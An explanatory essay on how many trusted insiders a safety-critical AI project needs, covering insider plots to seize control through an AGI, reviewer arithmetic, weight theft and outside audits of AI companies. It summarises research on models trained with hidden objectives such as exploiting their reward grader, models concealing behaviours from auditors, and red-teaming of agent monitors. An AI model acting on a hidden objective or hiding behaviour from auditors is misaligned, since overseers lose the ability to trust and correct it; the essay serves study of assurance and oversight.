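# How many trusted people a safety-critical AI project needs: checking the design, keeping secrets and resisting bribery

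## The question and where it comes from

A safety-critical AI project is one whose mistakes or misuse could badly harm people who have no part in it. Those people can seldom inspect the project, because developers keep their best methods and models secret. They depend on its insiders, meaning anyone with authorised access to the project's secrets, systems or decisions. The right number of insiders is hard to determine, because a smaller group has fewer people who could give the secrets away, but also fewer who would notice or object if the people in charge used the project for their own ends.

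An early and unusually blunt treatment of the question is *The Need for Human Friendliness* (2013), a post on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. Its pseudonymous author, Elithrion, wrote it soon after the Singularity Institute, a small research nonprofit, announced in January 2013 that it had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2013). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, coined the term "Friendly AI", though from about 2015 researchers spoke of "AI alignment" instead. The LessWrong wiki entry *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* defines a Friendly AI as a superintelligence whose effects are good rather than harmful. Elithrion wanted the people who build such an AI to have the same property.

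### A success that ends badly

Elithrion imagines that MIRI works out a theory of friendliness and uses it to build a provably friendly artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities) before anyone else builds an unfriendly one. A year and a half later, Yudkowsky is "god-emperor of the lightcone", meaning everywhere a signal from Earth could ever reach, and MIRI's other senior researchers are his ministers. The mathematics is sound, but the researchers wanted to rule, and the AGI does what they wanted.

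Elithrion put the chance of this at around 15%, given a success on that scale, by multiplying four guesses. Nobody can see inside another person's head (Elithrion gives this a 1). Many or most people are selfish (0.5). Looking altruistic wins more support than announcing a plan to take over the world (0.8). And people can act well enough to keep up the pretence, as spies do (0.5). The product is

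1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2,

which is near enough to 15% for Elithrion, who admits in a footnote to having picked the numbers largely to fit.

The figure of 0.2 is a rough guess. Many selfish people don't want to rule anyone, and if only one person in ten were selfish in the relevant way, the product would drop to 0.04. The calculation also describes a single deceiver, whereas the scenario involves a cabinet. If three people each had to be a deceiver, independently of the others, the chance would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008. But conspirators are not independent, because they seek each other out or one of them recruits the rest. The number of people who have to be in on the plan matters at least as much as any of the four guesses.

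The post's better argument, which does not depend on the arithmetic, is that a selfish builder and an altruistic one have nearly the same work to do until very late, since neither wants an AI that wrecks the world. An observer can therefore learn little from their behaviour about which one is selfish. Elithrion compares this to the worry that a friendly AGI and an unfriendly one might act alike while gaining power.

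One commenter doubted that a lone pretender could keep up the act, because after years of acting out a set of goals, the act might well become most of the person. The commenter thought a conspiracy could hold its members to the plan more firmly, but at a greater risk of exposure. Someone suggested in reply that a careful pretender could avoid the problem by treating every good deed as a step towards the hidden goal. Nobody in the thread had evidence either way.

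Elithrion did not consider any of this urgent, and used Yudkowsky only as the most familiar example of someone working on AGI. Elithrion thought that rule by Yudkowsky would probably be better than both an unfriendly AI and the status quo. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky hoped instead for a superintelligence that would set up better rules for the world, recede into the background and finally disappear once nobody needed it. That statement doesn't settle the matter, because a deceiver would say the same. Yudkowsky's argument in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) also supports Elithrion's case. Yudkowsky holds there that power corrupts people because evolution built that tendency into them, and that it would not appear in an AI's code by itself. If that is right, the risk of corruption lies with an AI's makers rather than with the AI.

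It was also not far-fetched in 2013 that a safety group might want to help build AGI. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky doubted that MIRI could approach an unrelated AGI project decades later, when disaster was close, and make it safe by presenting a set of results. He added that the work did not have to happen at MIRI itself.

Another objection was that the scenario gives too little weight to the words "provably friendly". Elithrion took the phrase to mean that the AI will correctly pursue complicated human-like values, which could be one person's values or everyone's. A commenter replied that the values have to be the appropriate ones, and that an AI that gives its designer power over humanity is almost certainly not Friendly, even if it comes with a proof. The next reply was that this definition is a little circular, and that there is probably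 no single set of values that all of humanity would want the future to serve. The dispute is partly about a word, but Elithrion has the stronger argument on substance, because a proof shows that a system meets its specification, and somebody has to write the specification. *Why a Human (Or Group of Humans) Might Create UnFriendly AI*, another LessWrong post, makes the practical point that people who can be relied on not to destroy the world may still do it enormous harm.

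### Three remedies, and the replies

Elithrion offers three ideas:

- **Extreme transparency.** The project fits the main researchers with microphones and cameras, and a hundred volunteers go through every minute of the recordings every day.
- **Very good lie detection.** Elithrion thought the technology of the time inadequate but expected that it might improve before anyone needed it. Someone who has rehearsed false goals for decades might still pass, because the answers would no longer register as lies.
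- **Organisation.** The essential team is huge, and its members check each other's work, so that a conspiracy is harder to arrange and to hide. Elithrion was frank about not knowing what this would look like, and granted that it would bring other problems.

Elithrion argues against letting the team write all the code and having somebody check it at the end. Talented programmers would have a good chance of hiding what they liked, and they could also change a few key lines after the check and launch at once. The post's example is a late edit to an AI based on "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. The edit makes the AI act on what the people in the room would want instead of what the people of the world would want.

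A commenter added a further difficulty that still applies. Much of what makes an AI friendly or unfriendly will be learned, and the AI will store it in its own internal form. A checker would need a tool to translate that form, and would have to trust both the tool and whoever supplied it. *Perhaps it is more important to trust the people* (2026) describes the same regress, treating the learned part of a model as a compiled program that nobody can yet read. Each layer of checking relies on a tool from the layer below, and the lowest layer relies only on trust in the people who made it.

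The commenter saw some hope for outside assurance. Assurance is justified confidence that a system does what somebody claims, backed by evidence that others can rely on. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone does not provide it. An honest team would want to be sure of its own AI, so it would work to keep the AI's goals legible to the team. Outsiders could then use what the team had built for its own purposes. This hope rests on what might be called a coherent design, one whose safety depends on a single explicit account that a few people can follow from start to finish.

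But everyone would have to trust the outsiders not to destroy the world with what they learned, and not to start a rival project with it. Anyone who understands a design well enough to vouch for it may understand it well enough to copy it. *AI and Trust*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2023), distinguishes the trust that people place in each other, which rests on morals and reputation, from the trust they place in laws and security technology, which force strangers to behave. A passenger will get into an Uber knowing nothing about the driver's character, because the app tracks them both. The commenter's trusted party would need the first, personal kind of trust, which Elithrion's cameras are meant to make unnecessary.

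Someone joked that history would come to know the hundred volunteers as the hundred Grand Moffs (the regional governors of the *Star Wars* empire), meaning that the watchers might join the plot. Someone replied that a conspiracy of that size would probably leak, and that bribing all the volunteers would be impractical if the project readily accepted more.

Both halves of that reply are plausible, but neither is quite enough, because the project's security depends more on how it divides the work than on how many people it has. A plotter may not have to bribe everyone. Suppose ten researchers each produce ten hours of recordings a day, and a hundred volunteers each listen to a different hour. A plotter who knows which volunteer has the damaging hour needs to bribe only that person. Assigning three volunteers, chosen at random, to every minute would make this much harder, but each volunteer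 would have to listen for three hours a day.

### Builders, checkers and commanders

People in the thread tend to conflate three jobs. Builders design and train the system. Checkers, who did not build the system, examine its design on behalf of others. Commanders decide what the AI is for, whose instructions it follows and when it runs. One person can hold more than one of these jobs, and in a very small project somebody must. In Elithrion's scenario, the builders are also the commanders, and there are no checkers.

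Adding checkers to that project would deal with a flaw or a trap that the builders had left in the design, but not with the late edit, because the commanders could launch a different design after honest checkers had approved a sound one. So a check protects outsiders only if the system that runs is the one the checkers saw, and if somebody who takes their findings seriously has the power to stop it. The 2026 essay on trust gives an example of the second condition failing. In July 2026, AI models under evaluation set out their priorities in reasoning that people could read, but nobody with authority to stop the run was reading it.

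Another commenter proposed spreading all three jobs across several teams. Each team would build its own candidate and check everyone else's, and nobody would switch anything on until all the teams agreed. The commenter recognized the main weakness, which is that if one team was far more able than the rest, the others might just accept its word. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, where one event or shared weakness makes several supposedly independent people fail together. Splitting up the able team would reduce this danger, but also the chance of building a friendly AI at all.

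### Secrets worth keeping and secrets worth breaking

A leak is any unauthorised release of a secret, whether by accident, for money or on principle. Whether it does harm depends on the secret. A project secret is information that the project as a whole wants to keep from outsiders, such as a key training method, and leaking it harms the project. An inside plot is a plan that some insiders hide from their colleagues and the public, such as a change in whom the AI serves, and leaking it gives others a chance to stop it. The reply to the Grand Moffs joke relies on leaks of inside plots, but a hundred people who would probably fail to keep a plot quiet would probably fail to keep the design quiet too.

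Adding checkers to a project can make its secrets easier to steal and its approval harder to corrupt. Suppose five checkers examine a design, and the project may launch only if at least four approve. This is a threshold rule, which requires the agreement of at least k of n people (here, 4 of 5). A rival who wants to know how the system works has to win over one checker. A commander who wants approval for a rigged design has to win over four, assuming all five would otherwise have spotted the problem and voted no. If the panel grows to fifty and the threshold to forty, the rival still needs only one checker and has fifty to approach. The commander now needs forty, and every checker who refuses becomes a witness to the offer.

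The example makes the large panel look slightly better than it is, because the checkers may not be independent. If all fifty rely on the same tool, the commander only needs the person who maintains it to tamper with it.

A recent case shows that an insider may need little help to spy on an AI company. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly planting a recorder to capture talk about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that the device was inside toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. These are allegations, and no court has convicted the engineer. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers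 took the case as a reason for AI companies to tighten employees' access to sensitive information. That advice is hard to reconcile with Elithrion's cameras, because a project that records its researchers all day and shows the recordings to a hundred volunteers creates the material a spy would want and gives many more people access to it.

The usual answer is to divide a project into compartments and share the information in each one only with the people who need it. This limits how much one person can give away, but it also limits how much one person can notice, which makes a plot easier to hide.

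A second asymmetry, less obvious than the one about votes, is that one leaker is enough to lose a secret but may not be enough to stop a plot. A stolen method works for the thief whether or not anyone believes the person who sold it, but a warning about a plot helps only if someone who can act receives it in time and believes it.

### Why nobody can take back stolen weights

The 2013 thread did not discuss model weights, the most important project secret in a modern AI company. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training produces them, which is very expensive, and they are stored as files. Anyone who copies those files can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the training or understanding how it was done.

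Most stolen credentials, such as bank cards and passwords, can be cancelled or changed, but stolen model weights cannot, because their value lies in the numbers themselves. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft for some time. The thief can also make further copies and pass them on, so the owner can't be sure of having recovered them all. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it, close abusive accounts or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machine. Whoever holds that copy can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

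Some developers publish their models' weights, and such models are easier to manipulate and can lack oversight, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Someone who steals a model's weights is in much the same position as a user of a published model, except that the developer may have withheld the stolen model because it was dangerous. A stolen model loses value to a rival as newer models overtake it, but the harm it can do to people without better defences does not fall at the same rate. An insider who sells the weights and later regrets it cannot reverse the sale.

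## What a few checkers can establish about an AI design

Letting somebody check a design means showing them things the project would rather keep secret, and that is only worth doing if the check establishes something. To vouch for an AI, a checker has to be satisfied on five points:

1. The project's written definition of "safe" describes something that outsiders would want.
2. The design argument is sound, so a system that follows the design would meet the definition.
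3. The code follows the design.
4. What the model learned in training fits the definition too.
5. The system that runs is the one the checker examined.

The assurance fails if any of the five points fails. Someone who is 90% sure of each point, with independent doubts, should be only 59% sure of the whole (0.9⁵ = 0.59). To be 90% sure of the whole, they would need to be about 98% sure of each point. A few good people can reach that level on some of the points but fall far short on others.

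### The definition of "safe"

At a few pages, the definition is probably the shortest document in the project, so six people can read it as closely as sixty could. However, they may not be able to tell whether it is right.

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, a LessWrong post from 2012, quotes a comment by Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money. Dai feared that a team would prove a design safe, then find that the proof was wrong or used the wrong definition of safety. Dai pointed to cryptography, where researchers were still making both mistakes after decades of work on proving schemes secure. Someone asked why proofs of an AI's friendliness should be that unreliable, when proofs that an algorithm is correct seem to fail less often. Dai replied that people can test algorithms and discard the bad ones before attempting a proof, and that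 "correct" is easier to define than "secure". Friendliness looked harder to test and to define than security.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought this understated the danger. A definition might capture exactly what the programmers intended and still be catastrophic in a way nobody foresaw. A checker who compared the definition with the programmers' intentions would then find nothing wrong.

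Checkers can still do useful work here by comparing public claims with the statements behind them, because the claims often go further. When OpenAI published its model's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, it included a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the published claim was narrower than the one the company had announced on a press call. The proof establishes what it states, but anyone who relied on the press call would have believed a broader claim. A reader who understands the statement can compare the two without following the proof.

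### The design argument

Mathematics has the best records of what happens when a few experts check a very long argument. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use to stack oranges. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. After four years the head of the panel reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations, and the journal published it anyway.

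Hales had meanwhile started a project to write the proof in a form that software could check line by line. It took eleven years. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams, Bauer and colleagues, 2017), which has 22 authors, describes the result. One part of the check used about 5,000 hours of processor time. During the project, *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2010) listed errors in the refereed version. The referees were right about the theorem but had missed these errors, none of which was fatal.

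Readers of a computer-checked proof don't need to trust its author, who could be careless, dishonest or a machine, because software tests each step against the rules of logic. The check also doesn't depend on how many experts have the stamina for it, because anyone can rerun it overnight. Readers still have to trust the core of the software, but this can be small. In HOL Light, one of the two programs that Hales's team used, it is a few hundred lines long. Readers also have to trust the computer and the axioms and, most importantly, agree that the formal statement means what they think it means.

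If an AI has a coherent design, computer checking helps a small panel that has to vouch for it. Wei Dai worried that the proof or the definition might be wrong. Software now deals with errors in the proof, but the problem of a wrong definition is as open as it was in 2012.

A formal argument also eases the conflict between checking and secrecy. A commenter on *The Need for Human Friendliness* pointed out that someone who had a theorem about friendliness but no AI would want to publish it, so that every other project could use it and many people would check it. A project could likewise publish the general theorem and keep only its weights and training methods secret. Any number of people could then check the argument without learning those secrets. The commenter was more pessimistic about a team that had the theorem and an AI ready to run, because outsiders could do nothing about it.

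### The code

The standard example of fully verified software is seL4, a microkernel, the small core program through which all other software on a computer reaches the hardware. Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* that designing and writing it took about 2.2 person-years. Proving that its 8,700 lines of C match the specification took about 20 person-years, including 9 spent on tools that other projects could reuse. The last stage of the proof found 160 bugs in the C code, only 16 of which had been caught by testing and other methods.

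Even then, the team had to assume that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written assembly code were correct. AI systems now write formal proofs, so another team could probably do the same job for far less. But the people who commission the proof still have to write the specification and decide what to take on trust.

Most checkers read code without proving anything about it, and they miss a lot. *Code Complete* (McConnell, 2004) reproduces figures from the software researcher Capers Jones showing that informal code reviews typically find about 25% of defects, while formal inspections, where a trained group follows a fixed procedure, typically find about 60%. In *A Controlled Experiment in Program Testing and Code Walkthroughs/Inspections* (Myers, 1978), 59 experienced professionals using several different methods found, on average, about five of the fifteen known errors in a small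 program. Pairs who worked separately and then pooled their findings did best.

These were ordinary mistakes, which nobody had tried to conceal. The rates are therefore probably a ceiling for a checker who suspects the builders.

### How much another reviewer adds

Suppose each of n reviewers has the same chance d of finding a given flaw, provided that it is the kind of flaw a reviewer could find. Suppose also that a share c of flaws is invisible to all of them, because they have the same training, use the same tools or read the same incomplete documents. The chance that a flaw gets past everybody is

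c + (1 − c)(1 − d)ⁿ.

The first term covers flaws that nobody can see. The second covers visible flaws that every reviewer happens to miss, and it shrinks quickly as n grows.

| Reviewers | d = 0.5, c = 0.1 | d = 0.2, c = 0.1 | d = 0.5, c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 82% | 65% |
| 2 | 33% | 68% | 48% |
| 5 | 13% | 39% | 32% |
| 20 | 10% | 11% | 30% |

With d = 0.5 and c = 0.1, going from one reviewer to five cuts the chance of a miss from 55% to 13%. Fifteen more reviewers cut it only to 10%, and adding others can't reduce it further. A large panel is useful mainly when each member is weak, as in the middle column. Otherwise it is better to find a checker who works differently. If someone with a new method could halve the invisible share, five reviewers would miss 8% of flaws, fewer than twenty reviewers of the old kind would miss.

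It is hard to say how large c is in practice, but there is good evidence that it isn't zero. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two universities separately write 27 programs to one specification, then ran all 27 on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, but in 1,255 cases two or more of them failed together, far more often than independent mistakes would produce. The students had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem, even though they worked separately. Reviewers who talk to each other have a further problem, which the 2013 thread anticipated. Most of them may defer to whoever seems most competent, and if a panel of twenty follows one member's opinion, its effective n is 1.

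*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* presents the extreme case, in which the Singularity Institute has a formal argument that its AI is friendly, believes the argument is airtight, and has had 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check it. Even then, Karnofsky puts the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, though he admits he has no tight argument for that figure.

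With a hundred reviewers, the formula's second term is negligible. Even if each had only a 5% chance of finding a visible flaw, they would all miss it less than 1% of the time. Karnofsky's pessimism must therefore be about c. He may think the design almost certainly contains a fatal flaw of a kind no human would recognise or, less extremely, that it contains many flaws. If c is 0.1 and a design has 22 independent flaws, any of which would be fatal, the chance that at least one survives review is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. His stated reason, which fits either reading, is that complex plans usually fail when nobody can try them out and correct them, and this plan would depend entirely on an untested theory.

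The commenters who replied mostly did not challenge the estimate. One said that a dedicated team might indeed fail, but that not trying would make an unfriendly AI almost certain. That may be a good reason to try, but it gives an outsider no assurance. Another asked who had ever proposed launching without tests. This is a better answer, because tests can expose flaws that no reader would see and so reduce c. But the results of tests on a weak system may not apply to a strong one, and nobody can safely test the full-strength system.

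A third commenter expected that machines much better than people at formal reasoning would come before any AI capable of improving itself. That prediction has held up well. Such machines help with deduction, where checkers were already strongest, but much less with the definition.

A little earlier, Wei Dai had received a different kind of reply, that a well-chosen team would know the limits of its own understanding and abandon any design it could not show to be safe. If so, much of the protection comes from the builders' willingness to stop, which outsiders can't observe until it is tested.

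### What the model has learned

Everything so far would also apply to a bank's payment system, but most of what determines an AI model's behaviour is in its weights, which nobody wrote. A commenter in the 2013 thread warned that checking an AI would be nothing like looking through the code for a variable called EVIL. Llama 4 Maverick, a model that Meta has published, has 400 billion weights. Someone who read one per second would need more than 12,000 years to finish, and still wouldn't know how the model would behave.

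Checkers have to investigate the model instead. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model the hidden objective of getting high scores from the software that graded its answers in training, even by exploiting quirks in the scoring. For example, the software gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, even when the dish didn't call for it. Four teams who did not know the objective then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model.

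Three teams succeeded, all with access to the model's weights and training data. The fourth could only question the model as a customer would, and it failed. This is the best direct evidence that a handful of people can discover something important about what a model has learned, and that their access matters. But it comes from only four teams and one model, and the teams knew there was something to find, which a real checker would not.

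*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang, Bowman and colleagues, 2025) describes later experiments in which an AI agent investigated the same model. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many separate investigations. If nothing were invisible, the reviewer formula would give 43% for just four independent attempts at 13%. Pooling many investigations did no better, which suggests that the attempts tended to fail in the same way, or that the pooling agent did not always recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. A panel of human checkers could have either problem.

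*AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), widened the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, which the models do not admit to when asked. The investigating agent did best with tools that only question the model from outside, and some tools that worked well by themselves did not help it. In the 2025 test, by contrast, the team limited to questions was the one that failed. The difference may be because the agent was worse than people at using what it saw inside the model. Success also varied greatly with how the researchers had trained each model, so a good score on models made for the test is weak evidence about a model trained differently.

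Checkers can use these methods to establish that a model has a hidden objective, but not to rule one out. Nobody knows how large c is for a frontier model.

### Whether the system that runs is the one examined

Even a perfect examination can't protect against a late edit like the one in the 2013 post. But checkers' prospects have improved most on this problem, because cryptography can now show that answers came from the model that somebody examined.

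Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a provider can prove which model produced a reply. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It can then attach to each reply a proof that the committed model produced it. If the provider swaps in another model, it cannot produce a valid proof. A checker who examined the committed model can therefore tell whether a given reply came from it, and so can anyone else, without becoming an insider.

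Anthropic built a prototype of this, FlashProve, with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Producing proofs takes about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load.

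That is a large improvement on the best earlier proofs of this type, which *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) put at thousands of times slower than the model itself. Lighter checks also exist, such as *TOPLOC*, which compares compact fingerprints of a model's internal activity. In its developers' experiments, it caught every unauthorised change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms.

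Proving every reply would cost 72 to 94 times the normal amount, so nobody will do it, but a checker could demand proofs for a random sample after the provider has sent the replies. If another model produced 1% of them, a sample of 300 would include at least one of that model's replies about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Sampling works well against a company that quietly serves customers a cheaper model, but badly against the late edit, where a single run of the wrong system might be enough. The proofs cover only the replies that come with them, so a checker learns nothing from them about another copy running in a different building.

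FlashProve also depends on human reading. Pogorelec reports that the system exists in three versions (the paper, the protocol in Lean and the code that runs) and that its developers do not promise that they match. Somebody has to review the Lean statements by hand. The part that produces the proofs has no formal verification, so people have to audit it in the ordinary way.

### What companies let outside reviewers see

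How much a checker can establish also depends on what the project lets them see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can only question the model and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited views of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine everything and retrain the model.

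Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, roughly what the unsuccessful team had in Anthropic's experiment. They also get little time; for example, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

Companies have good reasons to limit what they show evaluators. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator with grey-box access might work out a model's size and architecture, and that one who works for several companies might unintentionally carry know-how between them. They think measures used in other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms, can probably contain these risks. Attackers also target evaluators. In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed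 its systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

Even one or two outside checkers can find vulnerabilities when a company gives them access. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI, with the same result. But vouching for a system is harder than finding a vulnerability in it, because the checkers must be confident that no serious ones remain.

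METR's largest published review of one company looked at how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. That is about half a person-year, compared with twenty person-years for the proof of a microkernel. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the material the reviewers saw, which included training metrics, computing budgets, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

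The public can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. METR had kept the right to reveal that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz thinks METR has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. That may well be true, but readers have to take METR's word for it. The review lets readers trust a handful of people at METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement if those people are competent and independent, which is easier to check than a frontier AI company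 is.

Access to the unredacted version made a visible difference in at least one case. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from that version's data that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Nobody could have reached that second judgment with the same confidence from the public report.

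The terms vary from one review to the next. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined non-public evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which could approve what METR disclosed but had no editorial control. For Anthropic's report of February 2026, METR had only some of the internal evidence, obtained through other joint work, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains. METR (2026) was still able to reject the report's argument in May, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey too small and too coarse to show much about the overall risk.

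All of this assumes that the company is broadly honest with its reviewers. For an earlier report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR was pleased with the arrangement but warned that its practices at the time would not work against a developer who tried to game the review.

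## How many people a frontier AI project has to trust

A developer that wanted to game a review like METR's would need some insiders to cooperate, and a frontier AI company employs thousands of people. Anthropic had roughly 5,000 staff in June 2026, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*. The total is a poor measure of risk because most employees could not give away or alter a model, and because it excludes some people who could, such as contractors and the staff of the cloud companies that run the servers.

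Counting people by what they can do is more useful. The sizes below are rough estimates for a company of about 5,000 people, and one person may belong to several groups.

| Group | What one member could do | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| People who know key methods | Explain a method to a rival | Hundreds, or the whole staff if nothing stops them looking |
| People who can copy the weights | Give away a finished model | Tens to hundreds |
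| People who can change training | Plant a flaw or a hidden objective | Dozens for any one model |
| Commanders | Help decide whom the AI serves | Ten or twenty |

### Where the estimates come from

Author lists on technical reports give a rough idea of how many people know the methods. Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models (2025) names more than 3,000 authors. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (Liu, Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025), from a much smaller Chinese company, names about 200. Neither list is a count of people who know secrets, since DeepSeek's includes data annotators and compliance staff, and many of Google's authors probably worked on one small part. But both companies built a frontier model, so the technology alone doesn't determine how many people a project has to trust.

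Security arrangements also affect how many people a project has to trust. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, points out that methods are scattered across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Many engineers need to know a method in order to apply it, and some of the most valuable methods can be explained in a short conversation. If a company has good ordinary security but doesn't restrict each method to the staff who need it, anyone with a login can read about any of them, so the company has to trust every employee who is curious enough to look.

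Fewer people need to copy the weights, because most work with a model involves running it, which doesn't require a copy of the file. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, who disagreed about how many people should have authorised access. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure without an aggressive cut, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Since the low tens was a proposed reduction, the actual numbers were probably well above that.

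Company statements are vaguer. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared the weights of its most capable models only with Microsoft. That limits access to two companies, but both are large. *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, mentions that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops. In those cases, counting official permissions underestimates how many people have access.

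The estimate for training is the weakest of the four. It covers anyone who can alter the data, the code, the scoring that rewards the model or the settings of a training run. The researchers and engineers on DeepSeek's list, who make up most of its 200 names, are a plausible upper limit for a company of that size, and "dozens" is a guess about how many of them could change any one model. The security literature doesn't help much, because RAND and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues both concentrate on theft and largely set tampering aside. Their advice on access is therefore mostly about people who could steal a model, although someone who could quietly change it may be more dangerous to the public.

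Commanders are the easiest to count on paper. At Anthropic, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of most of the board, which falls to a separate trust, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). But people with formal power may not be able to enforce their decisions. In November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within a week after most of the staff threatened to leave.

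### The case for a small closed core

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the case for tight control in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), which he wrote in November 2017 and MIRI published more than four years later. He was answering a researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would look like, and he thought none existed. Three of his six requirements directly concern who gets access, and he described what would be adequate for each.

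*Trustworthy command* is adequate if everyone in charge, including every board member, fully understands how difficult and dangerous it is to align an AGI. The board must also accept that the technical leaders may have a way ready to erase the disks if the board suddenly decides to publish the AI.

*Closure* is a project's ability to keep its research private by default. It is adequate if everyone on the project understands and agrees with it and information goes only to those who need it.

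*Operational security* is adequate if a major government would need an unusual effort to steal the work unnoticed. Every member goes through the kind of screening governments use for security clearances. The AI runs in a server room that has cleared guards inside and no connection to outside networks.

These standards follow from Yudkowsky's view that a project would spend at least a year with an AGI that it could not yet use safely to stop others from building a dangerous one. During that time, anyone who got hold of the code could strip out the safeguards, run it at full power and destroy the world. He also guessed that leaked ideas would let somebody else build an unsafe version with a tenth of the labour. If he is right, a single leak could be fatal, so everyone with access needs a very good reason to have it.

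He remarks in closing that if a project with adequate closure merges with a laxer one, the combined project is only as closed as the laxer one. The same applies to screening, since the combined project includes people whom nobody has screened. By this reasoning, adding people can't raise a project's security and may lower it.

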